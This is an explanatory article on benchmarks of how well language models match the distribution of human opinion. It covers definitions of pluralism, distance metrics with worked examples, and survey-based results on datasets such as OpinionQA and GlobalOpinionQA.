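# Benchmarks of how well language models represent the distribution of human opinion

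## What it means for a model to represent a range of opinion

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask these models about issues that divide the public, such as taxes, abortion and city planning, and researchers have built tests of how well the answers reflect that disagreement. Most of these tests compare a model's answers with people's answers to opinion surveys. Others check whether a single written answer covers the views people hold. Researchers call this quality pluralism, but they mean several different things by it.

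A model can represent a range of opinion in different ways, and it can do well at one while failing at the others. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the research, uses the hypothetical example of a city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets, where 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep access as it is. A model could set out all three positions in one reply. It could instead answer from a viewpoint that the user requests, such as one that puts access for people with limited mobility first. Or it could give a single position in each reply, so that over many conversations the three positions appear in about the same proportions as among the residents.

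### Definitions

The usual definitions come from *Position*, a 2024 conference paper in which Sorensen, Moore and colleagues argue that developers should build and measure pluralism deliberately. They define a correct answer as one that somebody can verify conclusively, or one that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer is one supported by suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or one that "significant swaths of the population" would accept. Developers may add further restrictions, for instance for safety. The Overton window of a question is the set of all its reasonable answers. Political scientists use the term for the range of policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time, and Sorensen and colleagues extend it to any question.

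Under the definition of a reasonable answer, either evidence or popularity alone is enough to admit an answer. If a small pilot study hints that an unusual street layout cuts accidents, that layout belongs in the window even if hardly any resident has heard of it. So does a belief about traffic that a third of residents hold on no evidence. The paper does not specify how much evidence is suggestive or how large a swath is significant. Having two criteria may matter little on questions of value, since evidence rarely settles them and popularity mostly determines which answers qualify. On questions of fact, the two criteria can admit very different answers, which becomes a serious difficulty in scientific disputes.

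Sorensen and colleagues propose one way to find the window in practice: survey a population, group similar answers, and poll again on which are reasonable, with a minimum level of support. This procedure uses the part of the definition based on popularity but not the part based on evidence. Alternatively, they propose listing the unreasonable answers to a question and checking whether a response implies any of them.

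A model has Overton pluralism if its output contains every answer in the window and nothing from outside it. In the paper's notation, the output M(x) for a question x equals the window W(x). The model can give the answers as a set of replies or combine them in one reply, but giving only one of several reasonable answers does not meet the standard.

A model has steerable pluralism if, when someone specifies a perspective, its response is consistent with that perspective or follows from it. The perspective can be a culture, a school of philosophy, a political position or a particular value. Someone still has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as a nationality can lead the model to give a stereotype instead of reflecting the variety among the people the label covers.

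Distributional pluralism is defined only relative to a reference population. A model has it if it is as likely to give each answer as people in that population are. The opinions of a whole country, of one age group and of people who write on the internet are different targets, and no model can match them all where they conflict. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution a general assistant like ChatGPT should match, but do not answer. They also point out that nobody has collected response frequencies for many open-ended questions.

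Researchers have most often studied the properties for which human data are easiest to get. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by property and reference population, listing a paper more than once if it covered several combinations. Of the 38 entries, 18 concern distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and only 4 Overton pluralism. Surveys provide ready-made percentages, but researchers usually have to compile their own list of all the reasonable answers to a question.

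### Why the properties come apart

Suppose a model always answers the car-free streets question with the same balanced summary. The summary covers all three positions, so the model fully satisfies the Overton definition. But its opinion distribution, meaning the share of its probability that falls on each possible answer, puts 100% on the summary, while the residents split 50/30/20 among positions that the model never takes. If opinion in the city shifted to 90/5/5, the same summary would still satisfy the definition, provided the two smaller positions still counted as reasonable.

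By contrast, the model that reproduces the 50/30/20 split gives only one view to a person who asks once, so one person in five hears only the case for leaving the streets alone. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may be unable to satisfy every definition, and they say that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict.

A model that matches a population overall may also misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps these figures when asked to answer for each group still gets the overall figure of 50% exactly right, but it misses each group by 60 percentage points. A good national score is therefore weak evidence of steerability.

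### Base models and post-training

Whether real models behave more like the balanced summary or the 50/30/20 sampler depends heavily on how their developers trained them. A model first learns to predict the next fragment of a passage from a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The result is called a base model. Given a question, it continues the text as similar texts tend to continue, which may be with an answer, an irrelevant aside or a stray block of computer data. Since this training favors continuations in proportion to how often they occur, Sorensen and colleagues argue that a base model should tend to reproduce the mix of answers found among the people who wrote the text. Those people are internet users, who are not a representative sample of any country's adults.

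Developers then turn the base model into an assistant in a stage called post-training. They usually train it on examples of questions with good answers. They also use preference training, in which people compare or rate the model's responses and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In one common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate "reward model" learns to predict the raters' judgments, and the assistant learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Many papers call the whole stage "alignment".

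Preference training does not inherently keep the frequency of a model's answers in line with the number of people who hold each view. If raters somewhat prefer one kind of reply, the assistant may learn to give it almost every time. Sorensen and colleagues therefore hypothesized that current methods can reduce distributional pluralism, and their comparison of released models before and after tuning gave initial support. They were less sure about Overton pluralism, which might increase if users like thorough answers, though people also tend to prefer assertive ones.

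*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) reports an experiment in which the two properties moved in opposite directions. The researchers took 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial topics and drew five responses to each question from the base version of Llama 2 (7B), a small model that Meta released in 2023, and five from its post-trained chat version. OpenAI's GPT-4 labeled every response "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's responses took one side, while most of the chat model's presented both. The chat model's five responses to a given question also agreed with each other much more often, and its responses were about eleven times as long on average. On a separate set of 50 open-ended questions, the content that appeared only in the base model's responses was mostly unhelpful, so Lake and colleagues concluded that post-training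 had combined the useful variety into single answers and discarded little of value.

The result is good evidence that the form of the answers changed, but weaker evidence about pluralism as Sorensen and colleagues define it. A "both" label shows that a response gave two sides of a yes-or-no question, but the response may still leave out a third position that many people hold. To assess distributional pluralism, Lake and colleagues compared the model's responses with one another but not with a human survey. They showed that variety fell, but not whether the lost variety had resembled anyone's opinions.

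Varied output is not necessarily representative, though the two are easy to confuse because a model that always gives the same answer looks unrepresentative. A model that chose among the three street policies at random, a third of the time each, would be more varied than the residents and a worse match for them, since its spread would come from chance rather than from residents' opinions. Where nearly everyone agrees, a model that nearly always gives the same answer is behaving correctly, as Wu and Bodhwani observe. Judging whether a model is representative therefore requires comparing its answers with people's.

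### Who wants these properties

The clearest use for distributional pluralism is simulating surveys. Some companies now use AI to estimate public opinion instead of polling people, a practice known as silicon sampling. Political campaigns are potential customers too. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team has studied when parties can use focus groups of simulated voters. These clients want to know how many people hold each view, and in which groups, so a balanced summary is useless to them.

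Pollsters have been skeptical of using AI to estimate public opinion. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy, who directs the US organization's survey methods, said that Pew interviews only real people. Kennedy cited research in which AI estimates stereotyped groups, had more trouble with Republican views than Democratic ones and understated disagreement. Pew also ran its own experiment with "digital twins", simulated respondents built from profile information. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) reports that they estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of that report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), found that they exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and also made some answers look nearly universal. A simulated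 sample can therefore show large differences between groups and still misstate what the public thinks.

Someone who wants advice on how to vote on the street plan gains more from seeing the main positions and the reasons for each than from a reply drawn at random in proportion to public opinion. OpenAI (2025) takes a similar position in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. On topics with several perspectives, the assistant should describe the significant views fairly and give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". An example answer on raising taxes on the wealthy gives the case for and then the case against. Under the Model Spec's guidance on steerability, the assistant should generally agree to argue from any point on a spectrum of opinion, and a developer may have it answer as an opponent of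 affirmative action.

OpenAI's rule does not require the assistant to present every view on every question. If asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, it should just say yes. The proportionality requirement also addresses false balance, a danger that Sorensen and colleagues raise about Overton pluralism, in which a list of views can make a fringe position look as well supported as a common one. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but add that the models of the time struggled to do so.

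An opinion poll has to match the proportions of opinion to be accurate, but proportions may be the wrong guide for public deliberation, where citizens work through a dispute together. Sorensen and colleagues expect exposure to a range of ideas to improve deliberation, and they list it among the uses for models that can voice different perspectives on request. Wu and Bodhwani note that a tool for deliberation might intentionally give extra room to arguments that few people make.

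### Probe or target

Because these uses conflict, researchers disagree about whether a higher score on a pluralism test is a good goal. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys with the answers of US adults and of 60 demographic groups. The paper presents the dataset as a probe that helps developers and users notice whose views a model misrepresents, and "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". A model that matched the public exactly would also reproduce the public's prejudices. A model that adapted well to each group might help with personalization but also deepen polarization by giving people their own side's opinions. No single set of default answers can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

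Sorensen and colleagues cite this work but argue that, in many cases, developers should try to raise certain measures of pluralism as well as use them to inspect models. Their argument is partly practical, since a simulated population that lacks the real one's disagreements is a poor simulation, and an assistant that cannot leave its default viewpoint serves only the people who share it. They also argue from principle. Preference training aims at an average rater and treats differences between raters as noise, but Sorensen and colleagues regard those differences as information worth keeping and hold that many societies value pluralism for its own sake.

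The "probe" and "target" positions are closer than their names suggest. Santurkar and colleagues object to indiscriminate optimization, and Sorensen and colleagues do not recommend it. The latter say that distributional pluralism may be unwelcome in settings such as customer support, where a company needs predictable behavior. They also concede that a model faithful to a population will repeat a harmful opinion as often as the population voices it, and they suggest confining the model to reasonable answers. That would help an assistant but spoil a survey simulation, because the filtered answers would no longer match what people said. Wu and Bodhwani draw a more useful distinction, between estimating what people believe and deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. Accuracy is the obvious standard for the estimate, but deciding how to act requires a further argument that survey data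 cannot supply.

Researchers commonly call these tests benchmarks. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes OpinionQA and its cross-national counterpart GlobalOpinionQA as widely used survey benchmarks for checking whether models match the distribution of human answers. A high score on OpinionQA means that a model's answers are close to those of US adults on Pew's questions. This match is much more desirable for a firm simulating American surveys than for a developer deciding how an assistant should discuss abortion.

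## Measuring the distance between a model's answers and a population's

Researchers compare a model with a population by measuring the distance between their opinion distributions. They use several formulas, which can rank the same models differently. The car-free streets question shows how each formula works. Its three answers run from the most change to the least (broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, access as it is), and the residents' distribution is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Suppose one model always gives the residents' most common answer, so its distribution is (1, 0, 0), and another picks an answer uniformly at random, so its distribution is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

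### Distances for unordered answers

Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares. If P is the people's distribution, Q is the model's, and y stands for each answer in turn, then:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The result runs from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The majority model puts 0.5 too much probability on broad expansion, 0.3 too little on exemptions and 0.2 too little on current access. Half the sum of these errors gives a distance of 0.50. The random model's errors are much smaller, and its distance is 0.17.

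Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes from information theory, uses ratios instead of differences:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

If the model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. This happens with the majority model, and it would also happen with a model that matched the residents almost perfectly but gave no probability to an answer that one person in a thousand chose. The order of P and Q also matters. Swapping them reduces the majority model's divergence to 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms), because the sum then includes only the answers that the model gives.

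A heavy penalty for omissions can be useful in training. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models to predict how demographic groups answer surveys. They minimized KL(P‖Q) because it pushes a model to give probability to every answer common in the group. KL(P‖Q) is less suitable for reporting results, since a single omission makes the average over all questions infinite.

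Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The midpoint is above zero wherever either distribution is, so the result is always finite. It ranges from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms and from 0 to about 0.69 with natural logarithms. In base 2, the divergence is 0.31 for the majority model and 0.02 for the random one. Some researchers instead report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.56 for the majority model and 0.16 for the random one. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to state which quantity and which logarithm they used. For GlobalOpinionQA, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the distance from 1 to get a similarity score, which would be 0.44 for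 the majority model.

### Distances for ordered answers

None of these formulas accounts for the order of the answers. For example, two models might never answer "keep access as it is". One moves that 20% to the middle answer, giving (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the other moves it to broad expansion, giving (0.7, 0.3, 0). The second error is worse because it turns opponents of the plan into its strongest supporters. But total variation is 0.20 for both, and the JS divergence is slightly smaller for the worse model (0.112 against 0.118).

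The 1-Wasserstein distance counts how far the probability has to move as well as how much of it. It is the smallest total of probability multiplied by steps that turns one distribution into the other. On a single scale, that equals the sum of the differences between the running totals:

W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(i) − F_Q(i)|

Here F(i) is the share of answers at step i or earlier. The residents' running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, while the majority model's are 1, 1 and 1. The differences are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the distance is 0.7. Santurkar and colleagues turn this into an alignment score by dividing by the largest distance possible on a scale with N answers, which is N − 1, and subtracting the result from 1:

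alignment = 1 − W(P, Q) / (N − 1)

The majority model's alignment is 1 − 0.7/2, or 0.65. The random model's distance is 0.3 and its alignment is 0.85. The two models that never answer "keep access as it is" now get different scores, 0.90 for the smaller shift and 0.80 for the larger. A model's score on OpinionQA is its average alignment over the questions.

Wasserstein distance suits ordered answers, but numbering the options 1, 2 and 3 treats the steps between them as equal, although residents may see exemptions as a minor detail and keeping current access as a defeat. Some options do not fit on the scale. Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out and compare them separately, and they place a final option such as "Neither" at the average of the others. When the options have no order, as in a list of religions, Wasserstein distance would depend on the arbitrary order of the list, so total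 variation or JS is the better choice. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Wasserstein distance, JS distance and an equal mix of the two for answers to OpinionQA. The mix is harder to interpret because different kinds of error can produce the same value.

Alignment scores also look higher than a reader might expect. A model that always answered "keep access as it is" would be as far from these residents as possible but would still score 0.35. A model that always chose the middle answer would score 0.65, the same as the majority model, although only 30% of residents agree with that answer.

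### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Entropy is 0 bits for the majority model, 1.49 for the residents and 1.58 for the random model, the maximum for three answers. Low entropy is a quick sign that a model's answers are less varied than people's. But a model that reversed the residents' shares, giving (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), would have the same entropy as the residents while putting the wrong side ahead.

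A model's score also depends on how varied people's answers are. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) reports that the Wasserstein distance between people's answers and those of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, tended to be larger on questions where people's answers had higher entropy, meaning they were more varied. An average distance over contentious questions is therefore not comparable with an average over questions where most people agree.

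### Why a score needs baselines

| Model | Shares | Total variation | JS divergence | JS distance | Wasserstein alignment | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the majority answer | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Random | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 1.58 |
| Third answer moved to the middle | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Residents' shares reversed | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 1.49 |

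The random model scores better than the majority model on every distance, even though it contains no information about the residents and the majority model identifies their favorite answer. This is because an even spread of answers is never very far from the answers of a divided public. A model can reach an alignment of 0.85 on this question by guessing, and some real models have scored well largely because their answers were close to random.

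Researchers can deal with this by reporting reference points with each score. Suh and colleagues give two for OpinionQA, averaged over 22 demographic groups. Random answers had a Wasserstein distance of 0.178, while fresh samples drawn from the survey's own respondents had 0.031, which is about as close as a model could be expected to get. The base version of Llama 2 (7B) scored 0.173 when prompted with a group's description, hardly better than random. After training on other survey data, it scored 0.106, about halfway between the two reference points. Santurkar and colleagues use a different reference point, the alignment between pairs of human groups, such as Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

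Another measure is the number of real respondents needed to estimate the population's answers as well as the model does. *Synthetic social data* (2025) applies it to six language models, using the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. In its tests, samples of 16 people gave better estimates than the models over 86% of the time, and samples of 128 did so 97.6% of the time.

Random answers are an easy baseline to beat. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added a harder one, using an unpublished 2010 experiment on instant noodles in Korea. Shoppers had said whether they would buy, which of three brands they would choose and how many packs they would take under 12 different promotions. The harder baseline gives the shoppers' overall distribution whatever the promotion. It beat every model on the number of packs, with an average Wasserstein distance of 0.641 against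 1.467 for the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On whether people would buy at all, every model had a low JS divergence, 0.025 or less, but the baseline's was only 0.001. Some models did beat the baseline on choice of brand. The best, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had a divergence of 0.014 against the baseline's 0.074.

### Errors that a good score can miss

The model in the table that moves the third answer to the middle has the best alignment of the four, but it gives no probability to a view that one resident in five holds. Wu and Bodhwani give an example of a smaller omission, in which a group splits 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 over three answers and a model predicts 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Total variation is only 0.1, but the model gives no probability to a view that one person in ten holds. They recommend checking separately for missing answers and for errors on rare ones. Tests of Overton pluralism focus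 on such omissions by measuring the share of views that a response covers.

The opposite error, too much probability on rare answers, can also go unnoticed. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares models with human experts on a security survey. Most of the models looked close to the experts under JS divergence but far from them under a score based on the chi-square statistic, which gives more weight to errors on rare answers. The paper explains that the models reproduced the general shape of the experts' answers but put too much probability on options that few experts chose.

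Correlation is a still weaker test. It shows whether the model's percentages rise and fall with the survey's, but not whether they are the same size. Shares of (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) both have a correlation of exactly 1 with the residents' shares, although the first omits the third answer and the second is almost even. In the noodle experiment, the brand shares that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced had a correlation of 0.835 with the shoppers' across promotions, so the model predicted which promotions helped which brands. But it got the sizes of the shares wrong, with a JS divergence of 0.075, no better than the baseline that ignored the promotions and had a correlation of zero.

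A model can also match the whole population while being wrong about each group, because its errors cancel out. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 80% of one group and 20% of another choose an answer, and the model swaps the two figures. Total variation is then 0 for the whole population and 0.6 for each group. The example shows that this is mathematically possible, but not that real models do it.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that four models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's Llama 3.3 (70B), closely matched a population's overall answers but exaggerated the differences between groups. They gave the models the demographic profiles of respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, and asked for a probability for each answer. For the respondents as a whole, the JS divergence between the simulated and real answers was between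 0.011 and 0.023. But the models tied opinions too closely to identity, which the totals don't show. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers.

All these scores treat each question separately, so they also miss how a person's answers relate to each other. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compares models with the World Values Survey in six countries and finds that such scores overestimate how well the models match the survey. Some setups with high average scores produced typical respondents whose answers were more regular than real people's, especially on social and political topics.

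### Reference populations and sampling error

A match with one population is weak evidence of a match with the groups within it, so every score has to be reported with the population it refers to. Wu and Bodhwani's grid, which covers studies up to October 14, 2026, sorts them by the three kinds of pluralism and by three kinds of reference population: a whole population, a country or region that the study singles out for comparison, and a subgroup. Of its 38 entries, 7 concern whole populations, 17 countries or regions, and 14 subgroups. All 4 entries on Overton pluralism concern whole populations, so none of the papers tests whether a response covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

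Only one person classified each paper, so the counts depend on individual judgment. One of the four Overton papers is a borderline case because it measures coverage, although its stated goal is distributional pluralism. The grid leaves out studies that do not compare a model with an identifiable group of people, so an empty cell does not prove that nobody has worked on the problem.

The human side of the comparison is less certain for smaller groups, because survey percentages vary more by chance when there are fewer respondents. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) reports a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points for a sample of 5,511 US adults. Pew weights the answers to make the sample resemble the adult population, which reduces its precision to that of a simple random sample of 2,994. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion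 Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026) gives larger margins for subgroups, such as 8.5 points for the 230 Asian adults and 8.0 points for the 229 men under 30. These margins do not include errors from other sources, such as the wording of a question.

Chance variation usually makes a model look worse than it is. Even a model that matched a group's true opinions exactly would differ from the answers of the people surveyed. For a simple random sample of N people and a question with b answers, the expected total variation between the sample and its population is at most ½√(b/N), a bound that *Distributed clustering in partially overlapping feature spaces* (2025) uses for a different purpose. With three answers, the bound is 0.016 for 2,994 people and 0.087 for 100. The same bound applies when researchers estimate a model's distribution from repeated answers, so 100 answers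 from a model add a similar amount of noise to 100 survey responses.

Small groups can seem badly represented just because few of their members took the survey. Suh and colleagues estimated this effect by resampling each group's respondents and measuring the distance between the new samples' answers and the original ones. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.013 for people aged 65 and over, 0.063 for Buddhists and 0.083 for Orthodox Christians. The answers of the Llama 2 (7B) model the researchers trained were 0.115 from those of the older people and 0.180 from those of the Orthodox Christians. The difference between the model's two distances is no larger than the difference in sampling noise between the two groups, so it is weak evidence that the model represents Orthodox Christians worse.

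## Comparing models with national and cross-national opinion surveys

Most later work is modeled on two datasets from 2023: OpinionQA for the United States and GlobalOpinionQA for comparisons between countries. The models originally tested on them are long out of date, and so are their scores, but researchers still use the questions, the survey answers and much of the method.

### OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues took their 1,498 questions from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel, a group of US adults whom Pew surveys repeatedly. The topics range from guns and privacy to health and personal relationships. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and the companies had tuned the other five to follow instructions or match human raters' preferences.

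To measure a model's opinion distribution, the researchers showed it each question with its lettered options and recorded the probability it gave to each letter as the next piece of text. They then rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. The results held when they changed the prompt template or the order of the options. They left open whether opinions measured through multiple choice would also appear in conversation.

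A model's representativeness is its average alignment with a population when the prompt contains only the question. Each of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the US public as a whole than any of the nine models was, though this comparison slightly favors the groups because their members' answers count toward the national figures. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

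The table gives alignment scores for five of the groups. The models whose names begin with "j1" are AI21's, and the rest are OpenAI's.

| Group | ada (base) | davinci (base) | j1-jumbo (base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | text-davinci-002 (tuned) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.814 | 0.804 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
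| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.792 | 0.788 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.828 | 0.813 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.797 | 0.790 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

The base models came closest to moderates and people with low incomes, while text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came closest to liberals and people with high incomes. But text-davinci-003 scored lower than davinci for every group in the table. The drop was smallest for liberals, at 0.05, and was 0.11 for very conservative people. AI21's tuned model scored nearly as well as its base models, so tuning did not always lower scores much.

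The groups whose opinions OpenAI's tuned models matched best resemble the workers who rated answers for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. Those workers were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or older. Santurkar and colleagues do not take this as proof that the raters' opinions influenced the models, because OpenAI had not published who rated its commercial systems. All nine models poorly matched the opinions of some groups, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people and those who often attend religious services.

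Ada, the smallest of OpenAI's base models, has high scores, but its alignment with moderates is about 0.82, the same as for random answers on OpinionQA. The figure for random answers is converted from a distance that Suh and colleagues measured, and the comparison holds only if the two papers use the same scale. If they do, a model can have the highest scores in this table without containing much information about Americans.

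Text-davinci-003 scored low for a different reason. On most questions, it assigned more than 99% of its probability to one option. To see which political groups favored that option, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's distribution until nearly all of it fell on the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 closely matched the sharpened distributions of liberals and moderates. For instance, its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99%. If the comparison had used only the most common answers, the model would have appeared highly representative of Democrats, even though its answers didn't reflect the disagreement among them.

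To test steerability, the researchers named a group in the prompt, using 22 groups and a subset of 500 contentious questions. They described the group in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member. The score uses whichever description worked best for each question, which inflates the results because choosing the best prompt requires already having the survey data. Even so, every model except ada matched the groups only modestly better. The improvement was usually about the same for each group, so the models still represented some groups better than others.

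Later work sometimes treats the 500-question subset as the full dataset. Suh and colleagues, for example, describe OpinionQA as having about 500 questions, so an OpinionQA score in a later paper may leave out two-thirds of the original questions.

The last measure, consistency, is the share of topics on which a model is closest to the same group as it is overall. Averaged over traits such as religion, income and ideology, the scores ran from 0.39 for text-ada-001 to 0.62 for ada, with text-davinci-003 at 0.58. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to liberals overall but to conservatives on religion. A single label such as "liberal" therefore describes these models poorly, though people also hold mixtures of views.

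### GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic extended the approach to other countries. They used 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, trained with RLHF and Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to guide a model's behavior. Most of the model's pretraining text was in English, and most of the people who supplied feedback were North American.

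The researchers asked the questions in three ways. In the default condition, they used the survey's wording. In the second, they asked how someone from each of six countries would respond. In the third, they translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish.

By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they could still differ widely from the answers people in those countries gave. On a question about choosing between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of people in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia chose it.

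When the prompt named a country, the model's answers were on average most similar to that country's, but some were stereotypes. By default, the model gave a probability of 0.8% to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is "morally unacceptable". When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, the probability rose to 73.9%, and the model's written explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. In the survey, about 31% of Russians chose that answer, the same share as in the United States. Another 42.1% of Russians said it was acceptable, but the model gave that answer a probability of only 0.5%. The model therefore greatly exaggerated the difference between the two countries and understated the disagreement among Russians.

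Translating the questions into another language did not make the model's answers more like those of people who speak that language. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to those of Americans and Canadians than to those of Russians. The model translated the questions itself, though native speakers on the team checked the translations.

Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024), however, reports that nine open models tested on the same dataset were all closer to Nigerian than to American opinion before tuning and closer to American opinion afterward. The findings may be compatible, because changing how much RLHF one model receives is a narrower test than comparing base models with finished assistants.

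### Datasets with finer groups and other surveys

GlobalOpinionQA describes people only by country. *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) uses individual responses to the World Values Survey, so its groups can be much narrower. Its more than 20 million examples come from the survey's latest round, which had about 94,000 participants in 64 countries and territories. Each example pairs a participant's background and a question with the participant's rating. The dataset has 239 questions about values and 42 about background, such as education and place of residence.

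A trial used 36 of the value questions and 46 groups defined by continent, education and urban or rural residence, with answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each model's score was the percentage of questions on which the Wasserstein distance between its answer distribution and people's was below 0.2. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75%, the open model Mixtral-8x7B 72.2%, and the smaller Vicuna and Alpaca models 25% and 11.1%. A uniform distribution over the options did better than both small models. Describing the respondent's background improved the results of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral but worsened those of Vicuna and Alpaca.

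These results are for models from 2023. The researchers also drew five answers per question from every group, regardless of its size, so the combined human distribution does not represent the world or any country. The trial tests whether a model can predict the answers of a varied set of people, but not whether it matches a real population.

Suh and colleagues built SubPOP for training models as well as testing them. It has 3,229 questions from Pew polls that OpinionQA does not use, and 133 more from the General Social Survey for testing. Each of its roughly 70,000 entries pairs a demographic group with that group's distribution of answers to one question.

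Training on the Pew questions reduced the distance between Llama 3 (70B) and people on OpinionQA from 0.138 to 0.094. On the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs and which was not in the training data, the distance fell from 0.160 to 0.096. Random answers scored 0.208 on that survey, and fresh samples of real respondents scored 0.033. On OpinionQA, the trained Llama 2 (7B) did better than the 70-billion-parameter model without this training, so a few thousand past questions improved survey predictions more than a tenfold increase in size. These results are for models trained to predict survey answers and don't measure the opinions an ordinary assistant gives when asked.

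Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, use the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, whose sample of about 60,000 Americans is large enough to study groups that combine ideology, gender and race, such as very liberal white men. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) tests models from American, French and Chinese companies on the European Social Survey, conducted in 2023 and 2024 in 29 European countries and Israel. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) tests two Chinese and two American models on both an American election survey and Zuobiao, a Chinese survey on topics such as capitalism and traditionalism.

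Results from a public survey can end up in a model's training data. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own test, because the election study appeared in March 2023 and the training data of GPT-4o-mini, the OpenAI model they used, runs to October 2023. They think the data is unlikely to include results for each group, but it may well include summaries. The same risk applies to every dataset described here. A model that repeats published percentages may be of little use on questions that no pollster has asked.

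### Results for models of 2025 and 2026

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared eight models with the populations of 66 countries on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. It asked each model to state a percentage for every answer instead of reading the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment, 0.862.

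Models still matched opinion in some countries better than in others. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had an alignment of 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, but only 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. Its alignment with China was 0.817, lower than GPT-5's 0.835. The developer's nationality thus had no obvious effect on whose opinions the model matched.

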